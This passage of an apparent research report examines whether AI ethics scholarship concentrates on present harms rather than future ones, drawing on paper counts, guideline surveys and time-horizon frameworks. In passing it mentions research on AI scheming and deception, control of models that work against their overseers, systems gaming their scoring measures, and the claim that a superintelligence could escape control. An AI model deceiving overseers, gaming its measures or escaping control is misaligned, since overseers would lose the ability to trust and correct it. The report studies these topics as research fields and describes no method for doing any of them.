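# Why AI Ethics Research Concentrates on Present Problems, and What Would Turn It Towards Future Harms

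## What AI ethics studies, and what counts as a present or a future harm

AI ethics studies the harms that artificial intelligence systems do to people and groups, and what the makers and users of those systems owe the people affected. Typical questions are whether a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men, and whether someone can find out why software refused them a loan, and appeal. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists work on these questions. A neighbouring field, AI safety, studies how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing severe harm. Such harm might come from misuse, misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control (people can no longer correct the system or switch it off).

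Writers in and around AI ethics and AI safety have said for years that AI ethics mostly studies problems that already exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the two literatures and found that ethics research focuses on injustice and tangible harms, while safety research tries to anticipate risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, welcomed the work on present-day harms but observed that it rarely, if ever, examines whether the same systems could threaten humanity as a whole. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that AI ethics gives too much attention to speculative questions, such as whether machines might one day deserve rights.

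Counting papers can settle part of the question of what AI ethics studies. But a count needs a rule for which papers are about existing problems, and the obvious rules give different results. If a program in use today will widen inequality thirty years from now, the problem is existing under a rule that goes by when the software is in use, but future under one that goes by when the damage occurs.

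### Two fields and where they came from

According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), AI ethics grew out of empirical studies of systems already in use. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that the error rates of face-analysis software varied with the combination of a person's skin type and gender. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in American health care referred Black patients for extra care too rarely. Both groups of researchers could point to a product and to people it had treated badly. The field usually describes such harms as "sociotechnical", meaning that they come from the setting in which people build and use a system, not only from the model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorts the field's work into fairness, accountability and transparency, words that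 also appear in the name of its best-known conference. Fairness research deals with bias in data and models, accountability research examines which person or institution should answer for a harm, and transparency research tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people subject to them.

AI safety began with an argument by the mathematician I.J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines cleverer than any human could improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes how the early predictions of human-level machines failed, most AI researchers turned to narrow programs for single tasks, and talk about the distant future became slightly disreputable. In this account, such talk returned in 2014 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's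 book *Superintelligence*, as the success of deep learning (training large neural networks on data) was making long-range predictions look less fanciful.

Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. They credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophy into engineering. The paper set out five problems: how to stop a system from causing unintended damage while it pursues its goal, how to stop it from gaming the measure its makers score it by, how to supervise work too large to check in full, how to let a system try new actions safely, and how to make it cope with conditions unlike those of its training. Researchers did not need a documented injury to begin this work, because the superintelligence at the centre of the argument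 did not exist.

AI ethics has two main conferences, both founded in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts, and their peer-reviewed work appears mostly at the large machine-learning conferences, which also publish a good deal of ethics research. The two groups seldom write together; Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations were within a single field. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a young professional body, is one attempt to bring the two groups together.

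Researchers disagree about which work counts as AI ethics and which as AI safety. Silva and Oduro count only research on highly capable systems as safety, and put general work on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category. Roytburg and Miller include such work in safety. Studies of racial bias in chatbots could plausibly count as either, and Silva and Oduro classify them as ethics unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this is a choice, and that part of what they find about race and safety follows from it.

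The divide between AI ethics and AI safety is a poor guide to whether research concerns present or future harms, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it often stands in for the tension between the two. Much of the safety research in their collection concerns technical faults in models that people can already use, such as their weakness against inputs crafted to fool them. Silva and Oduro found that the topics closest to the catastrophes that motivate AI safety, such as scheming by AI systems or help with biological weapons, made up just over 1% of the field's conference papers.

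### Presentists and futurists

Baum named two attitudes found in both fields. "Presentists" think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" think it should go to AI that might one day transform the world. He meant these as generalisations and noted that some experts accept both claims.

Motives vary within each camp. Some futurists want to build general intelligence because AI researchers have long dreamed of it. Others start from ethics. They reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than present ones. Anything that could change the course of civilisation therefore matters enormously, even if it is unlikely. AI is almost incidental to this second group. It competes for their attention with nuclear war and climate change, but hardly with biased software.

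According to Baum, most presentists are AI researchers rather than ethicists. They like working on real systems and distrust speculation, and many think the social effects of their work are somebody else's job. Those who do take up social questions choose the ones their systems raise now. This preference for the present is normal in engineering and most of science, so critics of AI ethics are wrong to treat it as a failing peculiar to ethicists.

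The two camps have often talked past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI within 25 years. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, use the exchange to show how loose labels confuse a debate. They think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it is to work on the problem today and whether such work can achieve anything. A date for superintelligence would not have settled that disagreement. Also in 2016, the scholar Kate Crawford complained that worry about superintelligence distracts from discrimination by existing systems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities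 of researchers and argued that it is a mistake to see their subjects as disconnected.

### Four scales in place of one

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people had defined "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues in several different ways. Under one definition they quote, from a guide to AI policy by Miles Brundage, an issue is near-term if society is "grappling with" it today, and long-term if it arises only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because the first category depends on dates and the second on technology, a program that will widen inequality in thirty years fits neither.

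They replace the single line with four dimensions.

*Capabilities* concerns whether the research deals with current AI or something much more advanced. A study of predictive policing software sits near one end, and a study of how to control a superintelligence near the other.

*Impacts* concerns when the effects reach people. A self-driving car crash affects people immediately, while a gradual shift of wealth between groups, caused by the same generation of software, might take decades to show.

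*Certainty* is how well people understand an issue. Algorithmic bias is at the high end because researchers have measured it many times. The low end includes the kind of concern that the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought nobody could work on it productively yet.

*Extremity* is the question of whether to study harms of every size or to put the largest first. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, has said that, other things being equal, it cares more about developments that would affect more people more deeply. A researcher who audits one city's welfare software has chosen not to put the largest harms first.

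The first two describe when something happens. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the last two better describe why people choose their subjects, and suspect that the tension between them does much to divide the communities. The best-understood problems are seldom the most extreme, so somebody who wants to work on the most extreme possibilities usually has to accept limited evidence. That choice also reflects moral disagreements, such as whether people alive today, or the worst off, have a special claim on attention, and empirical ones, such as how fast AI will improve.

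All four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions are matters of degree. AI can become more capable in many steps before it gets anywhere near human-level general intelligence, an effect can arrive in two years or in twenty, and evidence varies in strength. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, lists six dimensions instead of four. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and deployed, but concedes that clearness is itself a matter of degree. He also points out that all such terms depend on the year of writing. An issue can move from the far end of the capabilities scale to the near end without changing itself, because the technology has advanced.

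His best example of how the scales can differ is the B-52H bomber, which the United States built in the 1960s and plans to fly through the 2050s. If engineers fitted one with today's AI and left it there, as the military left 1970s floppy disks in some of its nuclear systems, near-term AI would still be having effects thirty years from now. Conversely, some surveyed researchers expect human-level AI quite soon. If they are right, "long-term" AI would arrive in the near future.

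### Four hard cases

The scales are most useful for cases that people disagree about. The placements below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them slightly.

| Case | Systems involved | When the effect falls | How well understood | How extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring model whose effects last for generations | In use now | From the first rejection to decades later | First step documented, later steps inferred | Small for each decision, large if common and lasting |
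| Lost privacy norms | In use now | Under way, with no clear end | Data collection well documented, the change in norms less so | Very wide, perhaps irreversible |
| AI agents concentrating market power | In use now, or slightly better | Roughly the next decade | Mostly conjecture, with some precedents | Whole economies |
| Human extinction | Usually much more advanced | Date unknown, effect permanent | Least understood | The maximum |

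Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. The hiring model, for example, might turn down qualified applicants from one neighbourhood, who then earn less over their working lives and whose children grow up with less money and fewer useful acquaintances. An auditor could test the software next week and measure the first step. A researcher studying the effects on the children would need other evidence, probably from economics and the history of earlier exclusions, and would be guessing for a long time. Both projects study one harm from the same software. They are at the same point on the capabilities scale but decades apart on the impacts scale.

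Privacy is a harder case, because losing it can change the standard by which people judge the loss. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of current applications that rely on large amounts of data, which may be changing how much privacy people expect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that corporate surveillance has helped normalise a level of monitoring that people, at least in the West, used to find unpalatable. If that is right, complaints may fall as the harm grows. A method that relies on affected people to report harm will do badly here, even though the systems are already in use and anybody can inspect what they collect.

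AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, such as buying stock, setting prices or negotiating contracts for a firm. The fear is that the few companies with the best agents, or the few that supply them to everyone else, could gain control of markets that competitors and governments cannot break. Evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, writing about technology companies in general rather than agents, describe a 2021 dispute over a proposed Australian law to make platforms pay for news. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. The dispute shows that a large platform can bargain with a state, but it is little guide to what agents would add. There is also little research on harms from many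 interacting systems. Among the small group of papers that engage seriously with both ethics and safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on collusion, correlated failure or failed coordination between AI systems.

Agents that concentrate market power are hard to place on a single scale from near-term to long-term. They would count as a present harm on the first time scale and a future harm on the other, and they would probably not interest a futurist who cares only about extinction.

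Human extinction seems easy to classify as a future harm. It is as extreme as a harm can be, it is far from certain, and most people who write about it have in mind an AI far beyond current systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen dispute the assumption that the risk depends on such an advanced AI.

### Existential risk from AI already in use

Their argument relies on two definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction qualifies, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered or a tyranny that never ended. An existential risk *factor* makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, though it may not be an existential risk itself. The usual example is war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could push the warring states to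 use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that several effects of current AI are risk factors in this sense. First, governments that believe they are racing for AI may cut corners on safety and divert money and attention from other dangers, and a rivalry that turned military would raise the chance of a nuclear strike. Second, social media algorithms that promote whatever holds attention can spread false claims and deepen political division. A divided and misinformed public would respond worse to a pandemic or to climate change, as the spread of falsehoods about COVID-19 suggested. Third, governments use AI for surveillance, which could help a repressive regime make itself permanent. That would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if humanity did not go extinct. All three effects are possible with AI no more capable than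 the systems of 2022.

The early links are fairly solid, since researchers had already documented the surveillance and the disinformation when the paper appeared. The later links are plausible stories. The paper attaches no probabilities to any of them and describes itself as a position paper and a first step. It gives a rough ranking, with tension between states as the most important effect because it acts on five of the six sources of risk considered, but it describes inferences of this sort as speculative at best. The label "risk factor" also excludes very little without magnitudes, because almost anything that makes politics worse, including bad schools, will make some catastrophe slightly more likely.

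Still, even if the numbers are small, anyone who accepts that at least one of these routes could lead from software already in use to existential catastrophe can no longer divide research into work on current AI and work on existential risk, because some of it concerns both. For example, a study of how a recommendation algorithm spreads medical falsehoods is ordinary AI ethics, but with an added chapter on the next pandemic it would also be research on existential risk.

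### The years in between

Several of these writers say that dividing AI issues into near-term and long-term has left hardly anyone studying those in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe these as the effects of AI over the next five to ten years, in particular what different sectors might look like if current trends continue. They also mention the intermediate advances in capability that would come long before anything like superintelligence. Both said they chose to work on these issues largely because others had neglected them.

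*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson and colleagues, 2020) offers the best explanation of why the middle is empty. Researchers can examine the record that immediate effects leave. At the far end, they can stipulate what a superintelligent machine would be like, assume that its powers would overwhelm any political or social conditions, and reason from there. In the middle, AI might reshape information, behaviour and institutions while staying mostly under human control. Researchers have few good tools for studying this, because no record of it exists yet and they can't deduce an outcome that depends on what companies, governments and ordinary people decide to do. Parson and colleagues suggest studying the people and organisations whose decisions shape the technology, including what they want and what they know. Other work, such as the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI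 impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, calls for "anticipatory" methods for finding a technology's ethical problems before they arise.

Baum also hoped that attention to the medium term might reconcile presentists and futurists. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" holds that there is an intermediate period that both groups have reason to find important, given what each already cares about. For presentists, his example is autonomous weapons. Much of the debate about them is over whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. He wrote that the AI of 2020 could not do so adequately but the next generation might, so anyone worried about the weapons in 2020 had reason to look a few years ahead. Futurists should care about the medium term because that is when people will design whatever comes later. But he allowed that the medium term could instead be a "dead zone",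 too murky for presentists and too trivial for futurists. He tested the hypothesis on four areas, including corporate development and the military, and found some support and some cases that he could not decide.

The evidence that medium-term AI was neglected is weaker than the explanation for the neglect. It consists of what a handful of scholars had noticed in their own reading around 2020, and none of them had counted papers. Baum knew of only two earlier studies that singled out medium-term AI as a subject, both by Parson and colleagues, though he allowed that plenty of other work touched on it without using the name. The five-to-ten-year window that Prunkl and Whittlestone were considering opened in 2025, so some of what they wanted people to study in advance can now be observed.

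### What "future harm" means from here on

Certainty is the most important of the four scales for this report because so many of the arguments that follow depend on whether there is anything to observe yet. From here on, a *present harm* is one that researchers have already documented from systems in use. A *future harm* is one that nobody has observed yet, whether it would come from today's systems or later ones. Neither definition depends on the size of the harm or the sophistication of the AI.

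This definition rightly divides some cases into a present harm and a future one. The biased rejections are a present harm, and their effect on the applicants' grandchildren is a future one. An AI-assisted extinction is a future harm even if the AI is a recommendation algorithm from 2022. An audit that finds familiar discrimination in another hiring program is research on a present harm, although nobody had noticed that instance before, because that kind of harm is already documented. AI ethics could turn a long way towards future harms, in this sense, without studying superintelligence at all.

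Privacy remains hard to classify as a present or future harm, because observers can agree on who collects what data and still disagree about whether the norm of privacy has gone. The only remedy is to specify whether a claim concerns data collection, which is documented, or a later, undocumented stage in which society has stopped expecting privacy.

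## How far research leans towards present problems

The complaint that AI ethics neglects the future began as an impression people formed from their own reading. Others have since counted documents, but usually to answer a different question, so most of the counts need rearranging to be useful here.

### What the early guidelines left out

The first counts dealt with guidelines, the lists of principles for AI that companies, governments and research institutes published in large numbers in the late 2010s. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines, including those of the European Commission, the OECD and Google, and recorded which of 22 issues each discussed. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. He was most struck that no guideline discussed a malevolent general AI or a threat to human existence, although both already had a literature.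 He thought this might be because computer scientists, rather than philosophers, had written most of the guidelines.

The Asilomar AI Principles, a 646-word list in Hagendorff's sample, do have a line about catastrophic and existential risks, so "no guideline" is slightly too strong. Hagendorff ignored passing mentions unless a guideline was so short that it contained nothing else. Still, one line in 21 documents hardly changes the finding. Eight of the guidelines did discuss the future of employment. The Obama administration's report on AI treated jobs that AI might one day destroy as a respectable subject, but not extinction.

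In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) took a much larger sample, 200 guidelines from 37 countries, and coded time horizon directly. They labelled a guideline short-term if it addressed problems with current AI, such as discrimination, and long-term if it addressed problems that future AI might cause, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Guidelines that addressed both formed a third, mixed category. Short-term guidelines made up 47% of the sample, mixed ones 52% and long-term ones 2% (1.5% elsewhere in the paper, which would be three documents).

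Corrêa and colleagues pointed to the 1.5% as a sign that the long term gets little attention. The same results could support the opposite conclusion, since more than half of the guidelines said something about long-term impacts. Which conclusion is right depends on what the mixed group contains, and its label was very loose, with examples including existential risk, autonomous weapons, job losses and the need to update education. A document calling for more coding lessons and one warning of extinction could both have been counted in it. One member of the team also labelled all 200 documents, consulting the others on doubtful cases, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed.

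Guidelines are a poor proxy for research because they record what institutions were willing to endorse in public. Academic institutions wrote only an eighth of the 200, while companies and governments wrote nearly half. Almost two-thirds appeared during a short boom between 2017 and 2019.

### Six years of conference papers

The largest count of actual research comes from Silva and Oduro, who studied whether AI safety addresses harm to Black people. They concluded that it doesn't, and none of the safety abstracts they examined named a Black community. For the study, they first sorted ethics papers from safety papers on a large scale, and this sorting is useful for other purposes.

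Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four machine-learning conferences supplied about three-quarters of the papers, and three conferences on language processing supplied another fifth. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on access and equity, supplied only 2.5%. A language model read each abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, or everything else. It was instructed to keep a paper in ethics or safety when in doubt. A second pass, with much longer instructions, scored how central the ethical or safety concern was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped those in which it was a side note. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, together about 9% of the total.

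Safety research grew much faster than ethics research. The conferences published 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences grew nearly as fast, so the share on ethics stayed between about 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, and the gap was wider at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, which published 1,255 papers on safety and 836 on ethics.

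The topics of safety papers suggest that treating them all as research on future harms would overstate how sharply the study of AI harms has swung towards the future. Nearly three-quarters of the papers are on three topics: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers intend (398). Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on testing models for dangerous capabilities, two on control (how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers) and one on biological risks. Those 28 papers are 1.3% of the total. Six more were on strategy and forecasting, and one was on the welfare of AI systems themselves.

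The count of 28 papers is too strict a measure of forward-looking work, because several other topics also concern systems that nobody has built yet. There were 113 papers on scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise an AI whose work they can't fully check, and 37 on agent foundations, the abstract theory of how idealised agents reason. Another 19 dealt with many AI systems interacting, and three with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Adding these to the 28, the six and the one gives 207 papers, or 9.5% of safety research.

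Interpretability research could address either present or future problems. One researcher might want to know why today's chatbot makes mistakes, and another might hope to catch a much more capable system lying, but their abstracts could be nearly identical. According to Silva and Oduro, 37% of safety abstracts don't describe a harm, so a reader often can't tell what the work is meant to prevent or when the harm would occur.

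Their figures for agent foundations also show how shares can mislead. They describe the topic as having almost disappeared, because it fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the number of papers rose slightly, from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. Theorists seem to have kept publishing at the same low rate while many more researchers began working on chatbots. Over the same years, work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%.

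The topics of ethics papers changed much less. Over the whole period, 42% of the papers were about fairness and discrimination and 23% were about privacy and surveillance, and both shares stayed roughly steady. There were 187 papers on misinformation and public debate, 58 on labour and data work, and 33 on environmental and societal impact. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the big machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy, whereas FAccT and AIES published much more on governance, participation and accountability.

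### The evidence each field uses

Silva and Oduro also coded the methods and evidence that each abstract described. A paper could have several labels, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
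| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers at these conferences overwhelmingly test models. That is unsurprising when they study future harms, since there are no victims to interview yet, but they do the same in their many papers about products already on sale.

In the ethics column, fewer than one paper in twenty drew on a deployed system, and about the same number involved an audit. These figures are more surprising, because AI ethics has a reputation for studying real systems and the people they affect. Two-thirds of the ethics papers came from the machine-learning and language conferences, where a fairness paper might propose a new algorithm and test it on a standard dataset. Such a paper adds nothing to the record of the discrimination its algorithm is supposed to reduce, which other people have thoroughly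 documented. So AI ethics does focus on harms from systems in use, but it often studies them without data from those systems.

The two fields also differ in how often they mention harm to people. About 78% of ethics abstracts referred to some harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts and 2% of interpretability abstracts. The coding rule exaggerates the gap somewhat because it didn't count general references to catastrophic risk, including human extinction, as harm to people.

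### How much weight the labels can bear

Silva and Oduro checked their labels more carefully than most by having a second language model, from a different company, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time about whether a paper belonged in ethics or safety at all. They agreed 85% of the time about whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper, but most papers passed, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for this second judgment.

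One of the two authors then read the abstracts on which the models differed. On centrality, this author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. On the initial screening, the original model was right in only 12 of 30 cases. All 18 mistakes were papers it should have excluded, including some that used "bias" in the statistical sense. The second pass should have removed many of these. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, though both could have been wrong.

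For the question of time horizon, three other limits matter more than these error rates.

An abstract is a poor guide to whether a paper discusses the future. A researcher who audits a hiring program and then writes three pages on what future ones might do will probably mention only the audit in the abstract.

The collection also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, as well as the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Safety researchers publish a great deal in those places. For example, Silva and Oduro cite a well-known set of dangerous-capability tests, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, as a preprint. Silva and Oduro's 28 papers are only those from the main tracks of ten conferences, and the total amount of such work must be far larger. The collection misses some ethics research too, because a philosopher with an argument about the moral status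 of future machines would be more likely to send it to a journal than to NeurIPS.

Finally, the study's definitions partly determine its result. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people, "usually in systems deployed or deployable today", so a model following that definition will tend somewhat to put papers about later systems in other categories. None of their 20 ethics topics is for forecasting or for harms that haven't happened, whereas safety has a topic for strategy and forecasting. An ethics paper about the 2040s would have had to go under something like "normative and philosophical foundations", where nobody could count it separately. These choices weren't mistakes, given what Silva and Oduro wanted to find out, but they mean that the data alone can't show that AI ethics ignores the future.

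### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro found almost two ethics papers for every safety paper over the six years. Roytburg and Miller, who mainly studied co-authorship, sorted papers from some of the same conferences differently. They selected papers with a list of keywords, then used a language model to label each one's main contribution as ethics or safety.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that appear in both collections and reported how each team's labels matched the other's. The approximate figures in the bottom row come from multiplying out the percentages they gave for these overlaps.

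| Whose labels | Ethics | Safety | Neither | Ethics papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,091 | 2,226 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Silva and Oduro (first pass) | about 1,940 | about 680 | about 1,700 | 2.9 |

Both rows cover the same papers. Safety is slightly larger than ethics under one set of labels, but ethics is nearly three times as large as safety under the other.

The two teams mostly agreed on which papers were about ethics, but not on which were about safety. Silva and Oduro's model classified as ethics 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics. Excluding papers on explainability, which Roytburg and Miller also counted as safety, it classified as safety only 27% of the papers they had called safety. It classified most of the other 73% as work on the reliability of ordinary models or as general machine learning. A paper on helping a car's camera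 recognise pedestrians in fog, for example, would be safety to Roytburg and Miller but reliability to Silva and Oduro.

Anyone who quotes a ratio of ethics to safety papers should therefore say which definition produced it. Neither ratio is much help in judging whether research addresses present or future harms. The broader definition makes safety research look three times as large, mostly because it adds papers like the one about fog, which concern ordinary systems and familiar kinds of failure.

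### A review with superintelligence among its main themes

Some literature reviews describe a field with much more interest in the future. Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for work from 2004 to 2023 and traced how its keywords changed. In 2004 the prominent ones included "personhood" and "friendly AI", a term for a powerful AI that is reliably benevolent. Between 2014 and 2019 the new keywords included "accountability", "fairness" and "transparency". From 2020 they were "bias", "discrimination" and "opacity".

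If this history is right, AI ethics used to be about machines that didn't exist and turned to the present as products arrived. But the early field was small. "AI ethics" first appeared as a keyword in 2008, and it appeared once in 2014 and 148 times in 2022. In 2004, a few philosophers discussing robot personhood were enough to shape the field's overall focus. By 2022, doubling their output would have barely changed it.

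Gao and colleagues also chose seven key issues for the field as a whole. Three are transparency, privacy and fairness. The other four are superintelligence, the moral status of AI, rule by algorithms together with the "enfeeblement" of people who depend on them, and the Collingridge dilemma (a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change afterwards). All four concern the future to some degree, which is evidence against the idea that AI ethics deals only with the present.

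But they chose the issues by reading the most cited and relevant work, and they didn't count how many papers were about each. A few famous publications could put superintelligence on such a list beside fairness, even if fairness had a hundred times as many papers. The review is decent evidence that speculative questions are prominent in AI ethics, but almost no evidence of how many researchers work on them. Prominence may also explain why *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* complained of too much speculation while others complained of too little, since someone who reads the most cited philosophy will get a different impression of the field from someone who attends FAccT.

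### Three claims of unequal strength

People who say that research neglects future harms may mean that AI ethics neglects them, that all research on AI harms does, or that neither AI ethics nor AI safety covers a particular kind of future harm. The evidence differs for each claim.

The claim about AI ethics has the best support. Fairness and privacy make up 65% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, and both mostly concern kinds of harm that researchers have already documented. The same topics were the most common in the guidelines, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reached a similar view by reading the papers. The claim is fairly safe for the conferences but less so for philosophy and law journals, which none of the large counts covered properly.

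Whether research on AI harms as a whole leans towards the present depends on which safety papers count as work on future harms. The two fields together have 6,408 papers. The future-focused share is 0.5% if only the 35 papers on catastrophic risks, forecasting and AI welfare count, and 3% with the broader list of 207. It rises to 21% if one also regards interpretability and alignment training as preparation for more powerful systems. Counting every safety paper gives 34%, or 51% for 2025 alone.

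These sums count every ethics paper as being about the present, so they slightly understate the work on future harms. Future harms reach half of the total only in the latest year, and only on the most generous assumption. This supports the claim well for the main conference tracks, but the missing preprints and industry reports could change the numbers considerably. If most interpretability researchers have future systems in mind, the lean towards present problems was shrinking fast by 2025.

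The claim with the least evidence is that both fields neglect future social harms short of catastrophe, such as AI agents entrenching a few dominant companies or people slowly ceasing to expect privacy. Ethicists might consider these harms too speculative, and safety researchers might consider them too mild. The small numbers of papers are at least consistent with this claim. Ethics had 33 papers on environmental and societal impact, safety had 19 on interacting systems, and few safety papers mention people at all.

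But nobody can count these papers properly in a scheme that has no category for them, and some may be filed under misinformation, regulation or philosophy. An economist who models what AI will do to wages is also studying this sort of harm, but would publish in an economics journal. So the claim might be true of AI ethics and AI safety but not of scholarship in general. The guidelines are also slight evidence against the claim, since over a third of Hagendorff's sample discussed the future of employment.

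### Coding the time horizon directly

All of these conclusions use a paper's subject as a proxy for its time horizon, and the two often don't match. A red-teaming paper on safety may show a present harm, such as a chatbot on sale today that will help with a kind of fraud that is already common. Silva and Oduro classify privacy-preserving training methods as ethics, but such a method may address a future harm, such as an attack that nobody has yet carried out on a real system.

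The alternative is to read each document and record its time horizon. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, did this for opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers. They found 318 that mentioned AI, kept the 74 that were really about it, removed the authors' names and divided the texts among three academics from different disciplines. A piece counted as being about risk only if risk was part of its main argument. The coders found 31 pieces about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk and 32 about neither. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces about long-term risk, and none of the 11 was among the 15 pieces by computer scientists.

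Opinion pieces aren't research, and 74 is a small sample. The definitions are also flawed because they combine how certain a harm is with how bad it is. Bruinsma and colleagues called a risk short-term if it was concrete and happening now, and long-term if it was hypothetical or existential. A modest, plausible harm expected in 2030 would therefore have gone into the same group as human extinction. Because the study doesn't separate such harms from extinction, it can't test the claim that they fall between the fields.

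A better study might take 300 papers from each of four sources: the ethics conferences, the ethics and safety papers at machine-learning conferences, the ethics journals, and the preprints and reports of safety researchers. That is enough to estimate a share of around 10% to within three or four percentage points. Two people would read the introduction and conclusion of every paper, without knowing who wrote it or where it appeared. They would record separately

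- whether the system is in use, likely soon or much more advanced
- whether anyone had documented this kind of harm when the paper came out
- when the effects would reach people
- how severe they would be
- whether the harm is what the paper studies or only a reason given for studying something else

They would also need to be able to answer "can't tell", which for interpretability papers might be the usual answer.

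The common view of AI ethics would be wrong if a third of the papers from ethics conferences were mainly about undocumented harms. If papers on undocumented but moderate harms were rare in all four groups, the idea of a gap between the fields would have its first real support.

Language models could extend the coding to thousands of papers, but only after people had coded enough papers to check the models' work. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried a model on their risk labels and found it unreliable. Silva and Oduro got better results with newer models on the simpler question of whether an abstract mentions harm to people (kappa = 0.70).

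The coders would have most trouble with dates. A paper from 2019 warning that fraudsters would clone people's voices now seems to be about an everyday crime. The coders would have to classify it by what anyone had documented in 2019. Otherwise, every warning that came true would count as research on a present harm, and the field would look more short-sighted than it was.

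## The argument that future harms cannot be known well enough to study

Some people who prefer research on documented harms think nobody knows enough about undocumented ones to study them usefully. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) endorses setting aside speculative concerns, such as superintelligence and machine consciousness, in favour of "real, present harms". *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* is milder. It accepts that the moral status of machines is a serious philosophical question, but argues that anyone who wants precautions on the machines' behalf must face an "asymmetry of certainty", because the harms from biased systems are already documented.

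The argument has three premises:

1. Ethical work on a technology is useful only if it rests on reliable claims about what will happen.
2. What happens depends on the institutions that adopt the technology and on how people repurpose it, as well as on the technology itself.
3. Forecasts of such effects are poor.

Therefore, ethicists should study what they can observe.

Andrew Ng gave a short version of this argument when he compared worrying about future harms from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A planner who worried about crowding there now would have to guess how settlers would travel, what they would build and who would govern them, and would have nothing to regulate because nobody lives there. The comparison suggests that the problem is far away and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, but the first claim can be true without the second. The designer of the first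 Martian habitat would have to decide how many people its air supply could support, perhaps decades before it was full.

### Technological determinism

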